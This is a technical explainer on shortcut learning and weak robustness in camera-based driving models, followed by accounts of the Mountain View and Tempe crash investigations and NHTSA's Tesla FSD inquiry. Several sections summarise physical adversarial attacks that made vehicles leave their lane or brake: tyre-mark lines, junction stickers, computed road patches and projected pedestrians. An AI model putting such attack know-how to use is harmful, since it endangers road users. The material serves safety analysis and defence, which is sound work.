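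Removing the speed from the input would remove the shortcut, but the network needs the speed to decide whether to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues therefore kept it and also trained the image-processing part of the network to estimate the car's speed from the image. This was meant to make that part represent things that affect speed, such as free road, bends and traffic lights. Some cars still got stuck, but the success rate in the new town and weather rose from 66% to 90% without traffic. It rose only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

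A closely related failure is the copycat problem, in which a network that sees its recent history learns to repeat its last action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, each of these failures has so far needed its own fix, or the expensive general remedy of asking an expert what to do while the network drives, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. More data may not help either. The paper describes a robot-control network whose training target contains a term that the network can copy exactly from its input, so the shortcut solves the training problem perfectly however much data there is.

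### Predicting the path without looking at the road

The car's own motion, called its ego status, is a similar shortcut. Gagvani and colleagues cite two 2023 studies, by Zhai and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which found that ego status can be enough for a high open-loop score.

For example, a car is travelling at 10 metres a second in each of 100 scenes, and a simple rule predicts that it will continue straight at that speed for three seconds. In 99 scenes, the driver slows gently, by 0.2 metres per second squared, and the prediction is off by 0.9 metres at the end. In the remaining scene, a child runs into the road, and the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared and stops after 12.5 metres. The prediction is 17.5 metres too far ahead, well past the child. But the average error over all 100 scenes is only 1.07 metres, compared with 0.89 for a planner that predicts the emergency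 stop exactly and is otherwise the same. A small improvement in the other 99 scenes could hide this difference.

Later benchmarks penalize blind prediction more heavily. The Waymo dataset that Gagvani and colleagues used concentrates on rare situations such as construction sites, where continuing as before is more often wrong. NAVSIM, which Motzkus and Bernhard used, also checks whether planned paths hit something, leave the road or run red lights, so a path that resembles the human driver's can still lose points if it causes a collision.

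Neither change removes the problem. GTRS, for example, loses almost no points on NAVSIM for traffic-light violations, and a test that a planner almost never fails can't show whether its compliance relies on seeing the lights.

### How much of a planner's activity depends on the image

Gagvani and colleagues tried to limit this shortcut in their trajectory scorer by giving the network ego status and route only through the query token. However, the car's current speed and direction also affect the planned path directly, because the equations that turn accelerations and turning rates into a path start from them. If the network output only zeros, the planned path would continue straight ahead at the current speed, which is the same simple rule as in the example.

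To measure how much the image affects a driving planner, researchers ran 9,000 images through it, each with three route instructions and two fixed histories of the car's own motion. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the planner's last block, and calculated how much of the variation in those features was due to the image, the route instruction and the motion history.

| Source of variation | Share |
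|---|---|
| Route | 26.1% |
| Ego history | 24.0% |
| Route and ego history in combination | 16.9% |
| Image | 14.3% |
| Image and route in combination | 7.2% |
| Image and ego history in combination | 6.9% |
| All three in combination | 4.4% |

Suppose a feature is 1 when the light is red and the car is moving, and 0 otherwise. If all four cases (red or not, moving or not) are equally common, the light and the motion each account for a third of the feature's variation. Their combination accounts for the remaining third, because the light affects the feature only when the car is moving.

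In the trajectory scorer, the image accounts for 14.3% directly and 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining 67% comes from route and ego history without the image. So the features don't simply copy the route and the car's motion, but it is hard to say whether 67% is too much, because the planned path should depend partly on speed and route whatever the image shows. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres a second should plan a different path from one travelling at 5, as should a car turning left from one turning right.

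The percentages also depend on which inputs the test used. It used each route equally often, but most real driving is straight ahead, so it probably exaggerates the role of the route. Two very different ego histories would also give ego history a larger share than two similar ones. Some combinations, such as a motorway image with the history of a stationary car, may be unlike anything in the training data. A more useful test would measure variation in the planned path instead of the features, and use only histories plausible for each scene.

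### A car ahead and a traffic light

Motzkus and Bernhard found a more specific candidate for a shortcut in GTRS. Using circuit analysis, they traced the influence of a group of features that respond to a car ahead. These features affected every output, including the one for traffic lights. They suggest that GTRS learned a correlation, since a car close ahead often means there is a junction or a red light.

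That would be dangerous for the first car to arrive at a red light, which has no car in front of it, and it could also go wrong if the car ahead ran the light. But the link may be partly legitimate, because a path that stays behind a stopped car can't cross the stop line and so is less likely to break the rule. Motzkus and Bernhard measured how strongly the features affect the score but didn't test why. Editing the image to remove the car but leave the light unchanged would help decide between the two explanations.

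Reassuringly, the features had a much stronger influence on the collision outputs when Motzkus and Bernhard repeated the analysis for paths that would probably hit the car ahead.

### A camera that the planner doesn't use

A model can also ignore something it should use. The rear camera has no measurable effect in iPAD. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that the training data gave the planner no reason to use it, and suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM's data may also ignore it. A car 30 metres behind in the next lane, travelling 10 metres a second faster, will draw level in three seconds, so a planner that changes lanes without the rear view may pull out in front of it.

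The cause may lie in iPAD's design instead. A network that has learned to ignore a camera would usually still have a small gradient with respect to its image, so the lack of any measurable gradient suggests that the image may never reach the planner. iPAD concentrates on the parts of the scene near its proposed paths, and since these paths lead forwards, it may hardly ever use the rear image. More recordings of lane changes would help only if the image can reach the planner. An engineer could check this by measuring the gradient in an untrained copy, because if it is zero there too, the training data isn't the cause.

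### Models that answer without looking

Models that answer questions about a scene in words may also take a shortcut by relying on the question itself. For example, "Is the car ahead braking?" implies that there is a car ahead. If the answer to most such questions in the training data is "yes", a model can do well on them without using the image.

One way to test whether a model uses its camera images is to replace them with black ones. If the model answers 70% of questions correctly with the real images and 64% with black ones, the images add only six percentage points to its score. But a model may react oddly to black images because they are unusual. A better test uses pairs of real scenes in which the same question has opposite answers. A model that ignores the images gives the same answer to both, so it never gets both right. The share of pairs with two correct answers is therefore a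 much better measure of whether the model uses the images than its overall score.

Some models may instead ignore the words. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that vision-language-action models for robots hardly react to changes in their instructions, and cites the explanation that the large amount of visual information outweighs a short instruction. In *CausalDriveBench*, inserted reasons also had little effect on the planned paths. Good answers about a scene are therefore no evidence that the model plans its path from what those answers mention, so investigators need to test the path separately.

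### Separating a cue from a cause

Suppose a model usually stops at red lights, and an investigator suspects that it relies partly on stopped cars in the next lane. Those cars aren't a reason to stop when the light is green, but in ordinary recordings they mostly appear together with red lights. The first step is therefore to examine scenes that contain one without the other.

The investigator edits the images of 100 junction scenes to make four versions of each. The car's own speed and recent path are the same in all four, and the path includes no braking. The table shows made-up figures for the share of scenes in which the model plans to stop.

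| | Stopped car in next lane | No car in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 97% | 62% |
| Green light | 41% | 4% |

If the recordings contained only the two usual combinations, red with a stopped car in the next lane and green without one, in equal numbers, the model would be right in 96.5% of them. In the other two combinations, it is right only 60.5% of the time. On average, the red light raises the share of planned stops by 57 percentage points, and the car in the next lane raises it by 36. The model therefore uses the light, but it also uses the car as a shortcut. Its most dangerous error is that it would drive through 38% of red lights when no other car is waiting.

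The next step is a closed-loop test, because a single edited image can't reveal a shortcut that the model's own driving produces, such as the inertia problem. In a simulator, the investigator runs all four combinations with the car approaching the junction, and then again with the car already stopped at a light that turns green. The investigator should count collisions, red-light violations and failures to restart separately, because a single success rate can hide differences in how models fail. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in their random initialization, and one crashed into other vehicles more often while the other tended to stop for no reason.

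If the shortcut also appears in closed loop, the investigator can compare remedies.

| Remedy | Evidence that it can work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue from the input | Networks without the previous action performed better in de Haan and colleagues' tests | The model may need the cue for something else, as with speed |
| Vary the cue at random during training | ALVINN with structured noise | Someone has to know or guess the cue |
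| Add a second task, such as estimating speed | Codevilla and colleagues' networks got stuck less often | Some cars still got stuck |
| Try different masks in closed loop | Simple control tasks and games | Needs separate factors and a safe place to fail |
| Ask an expert during driving | DAgger improved the simple control tasks | Can need tens of thousands of answers |

For the stopped cars, a sensible first choice is to vary the cue by adding scenes with a red light and no other car, and scenes with a green light and a stopped car in the next lane. Engineers should train each version of the model several times, because in Codevilla and colleagues' tests with traffic, the random starting point and the order of the training images alone could change the success rate by up to 42%. The remedy has worked if the model improves on the two unusual combinations in new scenes without getting worse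 on the usual ones. Engineers should also repeat the saliency maps and image edits afterwards, since a model that can no longer rely on one shortcut may switch to another, such as the brake lights of cars further ahead.

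## Testing with false, worn and missing road markings

In a stress test, researchers add an edge that is irrelevant to driving, or remove one that matters, and record whether the car changes course. This comes closer to showing that the car would leave its lane than a change in the model's output for one edited image does.

Some researchers try hundreds of patterns and keep the most harmful ones. This can prove that a harmful pattern exists, but a 95% failure rate among the selected patterns does not estimate how often a car will fail on a road with tyre marks. Tests with ordinary shadows, glare or snow are more informative about daily driving.

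### Black lines on a simulated road

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) added black lines to roads in the CARLA simulator. The lines resembled tyre marks, and few human drivers would have followed them. The team tested two end-to-end driving models, one trained by imitation and one by trial and error with rewards. They varied the position and angle of a single line or a parallel pair, and recorded whether the car entered the opposite lane, left the road or hit something.

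Right-hand bends were by far the riskiest, while driving straight was fairly safe. In one right-hand bend, the imitation network's steering output changed from +0.58 (right) to −0.18 (left), and the car crashed.

To find out why, Boloor and colleagues traced the strongest responses in the fifth convolutional layer back to the image. These responses came mainly from the double yellow line in the middle of the road when the black lines were absent, and mainly from the black lines when they were present. The pattern with the black lines resembled one from a left-hand bend, where the network responded to the kerb. The team suspects that the network treated the lines as a kerb. This is plausible, but it rests on three images and a method closely related to guided backpropagation, whose maps can look much the same for a network with random weights. A better test would be to put a real kerb where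 the lines were and compare the steering.

In a fuller version of the study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019), a search program chose the patterns. The table shows the results of 600 runs per task when the program searched for patterns that caused the largest total change in steering. A run can count as more than one kind of failure.

| Task | No failure | Opposite lane | Off the road | Collision |
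|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand bend | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 22.7% | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right-hand bend | 0% | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These percentages depend heavily on the search. When the program instead tried to maximise steering in one direction, 99% of the runs on the straight road were safe. One reason is that the car often swerved and then steered back, so the two movements cancelled out in the total and the program didn't count the swerve as a success. The researchers attribute this recovery to training in which the car started from randomly shifted positions, similar to PilotNet's training on shifted images.

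### Stickers at a junction

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) tested both a missing line and a false one on a production car. To make the software lose a real lane line, the team had to place patches around it that they thought any driver would notice. They suspect Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

Adding a line was easier. The software reported a lane with high confidence when a camera image contained just three small squares. The team then put small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the car followed them as a continuation of its lane. It treated the real left-hand line beyond the junction as the right-hand edge of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane.

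Coping with missing paint may make a network more vulnerable to false paint, because if it can complete a worn line from a few fragments, it may also complete a false one from a few stickers. The junction made this easier because the gap had no real lane lines to conflict with the stickers. But Tencent Keen Security Lab doesn't report how many attempts it made, and the software dates from 2018, so the result is weak evidence about current Teslas. According to InsideEVs' *Hackers Cause Tesla Model S To Steer Itself Into Oncoming Lane*, Tesla replied that the scenario was not "realistic" and that the driver should take over if the car fails to recognise lanes. The first point is fair for deliberate stickers, but scraps of old paint can also remain at a junction by accident.

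### Patches that resemble road repairs

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. The version they used detected lane lines with a neural network and left the steering to a separate controller, so it was not an end-to-end driving model. The false marking was a dirty-looking road patch 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, which left the real lane lines visible.

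The team took 40 ten-second recordings, half from highways and half from local roads, and tried to move the car left and right in each, which gave 80 scenarios. They computed a separate patch pattern for each scenario and warped the recorded images to match the car's simulated movement. A test succeeded if the car moved far enough to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they assumed was a driver's average reaction time. The car had to move 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. The patches succeeded in at least 97.5% of scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average.

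For ordinary roads, the comparison with plain white lines is more useful. Sato and colleagues tried many positions for a false line and kept the most harmful one.

| Length of marked area | Computed patch | Plain white line |
|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 53.75% |

A short stray line therefore had little effect where real lane lines were visible, but a long one often misled the model. Old lines at roadworks can be much longer than 36 metres, so they are worth testing separately, even though most won't lie in the worst possible position.

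The physical evidence is less complete. On a 1:12 scale paper model of a road, the real camera device produced a steering command of 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch and 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The researchers also drove a Toyota Camry at about 45 kilometres an hour past cardboard boxes beside the lane, but they fed false lane positions directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes in all ten of these runs and in none of ten normal runs. This test shows what can happen after lane detection fails, but not whether a full-size patch would make it fail.

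### Projected people and signs

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X braked. When a stop sign appeared for 125 milliseconds in an advertisement on a digital billboard, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. A Mobileye 630, a camera system that only warns the driver, gave false notifications about projected signs. An earlier version, also called *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), reports that projections could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

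A projected pedestrian looks like a real one, so recognising it as a pedestrian isn't a mistake in the way that following a tyre mark is. The car failed to check whether the object had any depth. The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors detected no obstacle, which Nassi and colleagues think is probably a "better safe than sorry" policy.

Braking for anything that looks like a pedestrian is defensible, since braking for a picture is usually less harmful than hitting a person. There is no similarly safe default for lane lines, because a car can leave the road by following a false line or by ignoring a real one.

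### From a wrong frame to a lane departure

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide has 0.9 metres on each side. Suppose a constant steering error keeps it pointed 2.9 degrees away from the direction of the lane at 20 metres a second. It then drifts sideways at 20 × sin 2.9° = 1 metre a second and reaches the line after

0.9 m ÷ 1 m/s = 0.9 s

A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would begin to correct when the car was already 1.6 metres over the line.

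An error in a single frame is much less dangerous than one that persists. Suppose the output 1/r is wrong by 0.001 per metre. At 20 metres a second, this accelerates the car sideways at 20² × 0.001 = 0.4 metres per second squared. If the error lasts a tenth of a second, the car then drifts at 0.04 metres a second and would take more than 22 seconds to reach a line 0.9 metres away. At ten images a second, the model has over 200 chances to correct the drift. If the error continues, the car reaches the line after √(2 × 0.9 / 0.4) = 2.1 seconds.

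Production systems also limit how fast the steering can turn. Sato and colleagues calculate that if one of the cars in their study were travelling at 45 miles an hour, even a command to turn 90 degrees in one frame would move it at most 0.3 millimetres sideways before the next frame. Their patches worked because they stayed in view for many frames. A car at 20 metres a second takes 1.8 seconds to cross a patch 36 metres long, and its camera can see the patch well before the car reaches it.

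To correct a mistake over time, the model also needs later images that reveal it. If the model mistakes a false line for the edge of its lane, it will steer towards the middle of the false lane. Once the car is there, the line appears where a lane line should be, so the model's estimate of its position shows no error to correct.

Extra cameras help if the fault is in one camera, such as dirt on a lens, but they all record the same false paint. A side camera may still show that the car is too close to a kerb. A map of lane positions could contradict the false line, provided the car can locate itself to well within 0.9 metres.

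### Worn paint, seams and shadows

Wear can leave a lane line with a weaker edge than a nearby tar seam. The edge filter from the earlier example gives 160 for fresh paint (brightness 200) on asphalt (brightness 40). If wear reduces the paint's brightness to 90, the response falls to 50. A wet tar seam that reflects low sun might have a brightness of 140 and give 100, twice the response of the worn line. A network then needs other evidence, such as width, colour or position, to follow the paint instead of the seam.

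Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, tested lane detectors in CARLA against 14 disturbances, including cracks, road repairs, tyre marks, reflections and the shadows of fences and wires. They trained the detectors on 40,000 clean images and compared their results with and without each disturbance. Accuracy fell by 5.27% on average. Shadows reduced it most, by 7.20%.

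You can't tell from these averages whether a car would leave its lane. A detector that is wrong for 5% of a one-minute drive is wrong for three seconds in total. Errors scattered over single frames may have no visible effect, but three seconds of errors in a row is more than three times the 0.9 seconds in the example. Zhang and colleagues did observe accidents in closed-loop simulation with both openpilot and LMDrive, a driving model that uses a vision-language model.

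Worn paint and old lines at roadworks are common, but nobody seems to have directly measured how they affect driving models. The closest substitute is Zhang and colleagues' work with road repairs, some of which look like lane lines. A useful experiment would fade the correct line in steps while an old line beside it leads elsewhere, and record the contrast at which the car starts following the old line.

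### Snow, glare and blur on a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* tested the PilotNet-type network mentioned earlier, which steered a Volkswagen Passat at 20 kilometres an hour along a street without lane markings. Software altered the live camera images at up to five levels of strength. The researchers began with the strongest level and tried weaker ones only after a failure. The table compares the results on the road with the offline error, which is the average squared change in steering on recorded images.

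| Change to the image | Offline error | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Too unstable to start at levels 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Turned too little in bends at levels 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed at level 5 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | Turned too little at level 5 |
| Blur as if through rough glass | 0.23 | Turned too sharply at levels 3 to 5 |
| Snow | 0.21 | Completed at level 5 |
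| Filter that keeps mainly fine detail and edges | 0.10 | Collision at level 5 |
| Dotted lines laid over the image | 0.08 | Completed at level 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.07 | Completed at level 5 |

The offline error predicted the failures poorly. Raindrops changed the steering on recorded images far more than rough-glass blur did, but only the blur made the car fail. At level 2 of the same blur, the car completed the route but drove poorly, on average about 1.3 metres from its normal path.

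The two snow simulations had opposite results, so a claim that a model "copes with snow" means little without a description of the images. The test with dotted lines is the closest one here to a test of false markings, and the car ignored the lines well enough to finish. This offers limited reassurance, because the network was trained on a street without lane lines, which did little to teach it to follow them.

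The road results also call for caution because there were few runs per setting and the car was slow. The total of 119 runs, which includes tests of a separate lidar system, implies about one run per setting, and a system that fails half the time could still complete one run. At 20 kilometres an hour, a heading error of 2.9 degrees makes the car drift 0.28 metres a second, so it takes 3.2 seconds to drift 0.9 metres, compared with 0.9 seconds at about 70 kilometres an hour.

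### Models from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the black-line or road-patch experiments on a 2026 planner under the same conditions, so it isn't clear whether newer models resist the lines and patches that fooled older ones. Related tests show that at least some newer models are still vulnerable.

In *Off the Rails* (2026), a patch designed to cause collisions succeeded against all four planners on one selected recording, while a patch with a random texture had no consistent effect. Over a much larger set of recordings, the share of DiffusionDrive's plans with too little time to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%, while GTRS-Dense lost at most 3.3% of its score. Direct changes to GTRS-Dense's input images still substantially worsened its performance, so it is not generally robust.

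*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested a driving model on a physical platform, with the instruction to go straight. Without a patch, the average steering angle was 1.4 degrees in one setting and 0.3 in another. When a phone screen displayed patches for left, straight and right in turn, the steering changed with them. This is good evidence that such patterns can work through a real camera and under real lighting, but a small platform facing a phone is very different from a car on a motorway.

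Zhang and colleagues' study scored vision-language models and lane detectors differently, so the effects of ordinary disturbances on their scores can't be compared. The vision-language models' score fell by 2.03%, based on a language model's grading of their written answers. The lane detectors were scored on the position of lane lines, and their score fell by 5.27%.

Removing visual detail can raise a model's open-loop error only slightly while making its closed-loop driving much worse. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) used downsampling to remove 90% of the visual information. The open-loop error rose by 2.6%, from 0.311 to 0.319 metres, but the closed-loop score fell by 31.5% and the share of runs with a collision rose from 76.6% to 85.0%. When a different method removed 90%, the share was 75.5%, so which information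 remains probably matters. The model crashed in most of these difficult scenes even with full images, so the results may not apply to models that drive better.

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026) shows a scene in which one model left the drivable area once the blur was strong enough, while another, DriveBase+, kept its score above 91. The researchers selected scenes by a fixed rule that required roughly this difference, so the example shows that two current models can react very differently to the same blur, but not how often they do.

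It is also worth checking what a model uses when markings are missing. *DriveAction* (2025) tested GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, without the visual and language information it normally received. The model often chose to change lanes in the direction of the navigation instruction, whether or not the car was already in the correct lane. If a driving model did the same on a road with worn markings, a saliency map of the road could not show why it left its lane.

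### Defences

The evidence that training on altered images helps is strongest for ordinary weather. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that, after one altered copy of every training image was added to its training data, a network coped better when driving a car with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, glare, a wet road or heavy cloud, and still drove normally in good conditions. The test is more convincing because the disturbances were real rather than simulated, although each condition had only three runs on one street. Zhang and colleagues pasted image regions that had misled their lane detectors into new training images, which improved the detectors' results by 4.23%. As with ALVINN's structured noise, this kind of training requires someone to anticipate roughly what will go wrong.

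Filtering the input during driving takes fewer resources but worked badly against designed patches. Sato and colleagues tried five filters, including compression, added noise and blur. At settings that still allowed normal driving in every scenario, the patches succeeded in 99 to 100% of cases.

Checking for consistency over time should help against short-lived errors. If a car had to detect a stop sign for half a second before reacting, the 125-millisecond sign would have no effect, but at 20 metres a second the car would have 10 metres less to brake for every real sign. The check doesn't help against paint, which is there in every frame. Openpilot's lane detector already used information from earlier frames, and the road patches still worked. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) proposes repairing degraded camera frames over time without retraining the model. This could compensate for a moment of glare,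 but earlier frames can't show a pedestrian who steps out during the glare.

Networks can also detect fake objects. Nassi and colleagues combined four small networks that assess an object's light, context, surface and depth from the camera image. In their test, the combination detected 99.4% of the projected or displayed objects with no false alarms. But a car passes so many real signs and people that even a very low rate of false alarms could sometimes make it ignore one.

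Extra sensors help only if the software uses their data, as the Tesla with radar showed. Lidar can measure kerbs and barriers, and sometimes also the difference in reflection between paint and asphalt. Sato and colleagues discuss lidar and maps as defences but didn't test either, and they warn that a map could cause false alarms if the car's estimated position is wrong. In the Passat experiments, a separate driving system that relied on lidar failed at all three levels of simulated rain, although it kept about 91% of its detections on recorded data. It briefly stopped detecting cars and then detected them again, which may have been enough to cause a collision.

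An extra check is most useful when it doesn't depend on the component that may be wrong. In the Camry tests, the lane departure warning didn't sound because it used the same false lane positions as the steering. The forward collision warning didn't use those positions, but it sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never engaged. Because the car would reach the lane line in 0.9 seconds, a warning would leave the driver too little time to react. A system with a second source of lane position would therefore have to detect the conflict between the two sources and correct the steering itself.

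## Checking test results against crashes and defect investigations

Staged tests with false or faded markings show that a car can follow the wrong line, but not whether this happens in ordinary traffic. The best public evidence of whether it does comes from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and recommends changes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates suspected defects and can require recalls. Their documents are usually reliable about what a car did, but much less reliable about which part of the image made it do so.

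The two best-documented crashes happened in March 2018. Neither car used an end-to-end driving model, so the crashes are evidence about the risks of relying on particular cues, not about end-to-end training.

### Mountain View: two lines that weren't a lane

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X hit the crash cushion at the end of a concrete barrier on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was controlling the steering and speed. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), the car was in the second lane from the left, and the leftmost lane was an exit. About 192 metres before the crash cushion, the solid white line between these lanes split into two lines that moved apart to form a gore, a triangle of pavement that isn't meant for traffic. The gore was 5.3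 metres wide at the cushion and had no markings inside.

The gore's right-hand line was also the left-hand line of the Tesla's lane. It was faded along the first half of the gore, while the gore's left-hand line was clearer. A system that mistook the clearer line for the edge of its own lane would steer left, into the gore.

The car's log shows that it did steer left:

- **10 to 6 seconds before impact:** The car followed another vehicle at 64 to 66 miles an hour, about 25 metres behind it.
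- **5.9 seconds:** Autopilot turned the steering wheel 5.6 degrees to the left. The car was 171 metres from the cushion, so it had passed the point where the line split less than a second earlier.
- **3.9 seconds:** The car was inside the gore, 114 metres from the cushion, and no longer detected a vehicle ahead. It began to accelerate from 62 miles an hour towards the 75 that the driver had set.
- **Impact:** The car hit the cushion at 71 miles an hour. It had given no collision warning and had not braked automatically, and the driver had neither braked nor steered.

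GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* adds, citing the NTSB, that the car lost the lane lines and about 3.5 seconds before impact was tracking both lines of the gore, the right-hand one with high confidence. If the gore widened evenly, these lines were then about 2.5 metres apart, whereas the traffic lanes there were 3.5 to 3.9 metres wide. The software therefore seems to have accepted a "lane" that was about a metre too narrow. Once the car was centred between the two lines, it had no centring error to correct.

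The explanation that Autopilot followed the clearer line fits all of this, but the evidence for each part of it differs in strength.

| Claim | Basis | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot steered left just after the split | The car's log | Strong |
| The gore's right-hand line was faded | NTSB's drive past the site four days later, at the same time of day | Strong |
| The software lost the lane or preferred the clearer line | Inference by Tesla's engineers | Plausible, but untested |
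| Low sun affected the camera | The sun's calculated position | Unresolved |

The NTSB concluded that limitations in the vision system's processing software caused the car to leave its lane, but that the exact reason was unknown. It could not determine the effect of the sun, which was 6 degrees to the left of the camera's direction and about 26 degrees above the horizon. For a person, the sun caused only minor glare and the lines were visible.

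An investigator could have tested the main explanation by editing the recorded images to restore the faded line and running the same software again. The NTSB describes no such test in its analysis. Tesla told the NTSB that painting stripes inside the gore would not have changed the steering of the software installed at the time, though it might help newer versions. Tesla may well be right, but the report contains no other evidence for this claim.

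The best sign that the error was repeatable comes from the car's earlier trips. The driver had told a friend that Autopilot had nearly taken him into the barrier at this exit. The NTSB searched 15 days of logs from his morning commute and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, Autopilot steered left and the driver corrected it within two seconds. The logs contained no GPS positions, so the NTSB inferred the location from his usual route and timing.

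Other vehicles had hit the same cushion at least five times in the previous three years, and it had needed more than twice as many repairs as any other left-exit cushion in the district. Most of those drivers were presumably steering manually, so a difficult road layout probably contributed to the crash. A fair judgement of Autopilot would compare how often it and human drivers entered the gore per thousand passes, but nobody has published those figures.

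### Tempe: a category that kept changing

Five days earlier, on the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, used a modular pipeline.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the car's output almost moment by moment.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted movement |
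|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
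| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software then failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's category changed. Without her earlier positions, it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was, and both predictions were wrong for a person crossing the road.

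Calculating her movement didn't require classifying her. If an object is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and one second later is 4.6 metres from the path, then at that speed it will reach the path in about 3.3 more seconds, whether it is a person, a bicycle or a loose wheel. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier position, which this calculation needs.

The car was travelling at 20 metres a second. Uber had limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the braking could build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Under those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. It had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds earlier, but when it needed to start braking, it still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

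The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake immediately, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. Uber was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

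Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its category changes, to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake without the earlier delay. It then ran the crash's sensor data through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, the new software identified the victim as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is good evidence that the crash was avoidable with the same sensors. But the new version also contained other changes, so the simulation doesn't show how much the tracking history mattered. Running the same data through the old software with only the tracking history restored would have shown that.

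### Following lines and waiting for categories

The Mountain View crash shows the risk of following lines. The car had two clear lines to steer between, and its software evidently didn't recognise that the space between them wasn't a lane. The Tempe crash shows the opposite risk, of waiting until an object has a stable classification before using evidence about its movement.

But the Mountain View crash also involved a missing category, because Tesla had designed its collision warning and automatic braking mainly to detect vehicles, not crash cushions. A system that braked for any large object in its path might have prevented the crash even after the steering error. The NTSB found a similar limitation in three other Autopilot crashes, in which the cars hit a parked fire truck and the sides of two lorries. This supports the case for treating any occupied space as an obstacle, however the system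 classifies it.

### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla

NHTSA's largest current investigation of camera-based driving concerns Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. The investigation began on 17 October 2024 with four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). By then it covered nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. NHTSA (2026) estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected.

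The suspected defect is that FSD fails to detect when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras' view, and so doesn't warn the driver in time. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the degraded view or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

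This is direct evidence that poor images contributed to crashes, but it doesn't identify the missing feature. Glare could hide the car ahead completely, or it could leave the outline visible but weaken the contrast the network needs. The first problem requires another sensor or a lower speed, while better training might be enough to fix the second.

Tesla told NHTSA that an update to its detection of degraded visibility might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It has said publicly that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation from glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released this or which cars had it. Three out of nine is a modest result even by Tesla's own analysis, though "affected" could mean anything from an earlier warning to a prevented crash.

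On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. One concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. In another, NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

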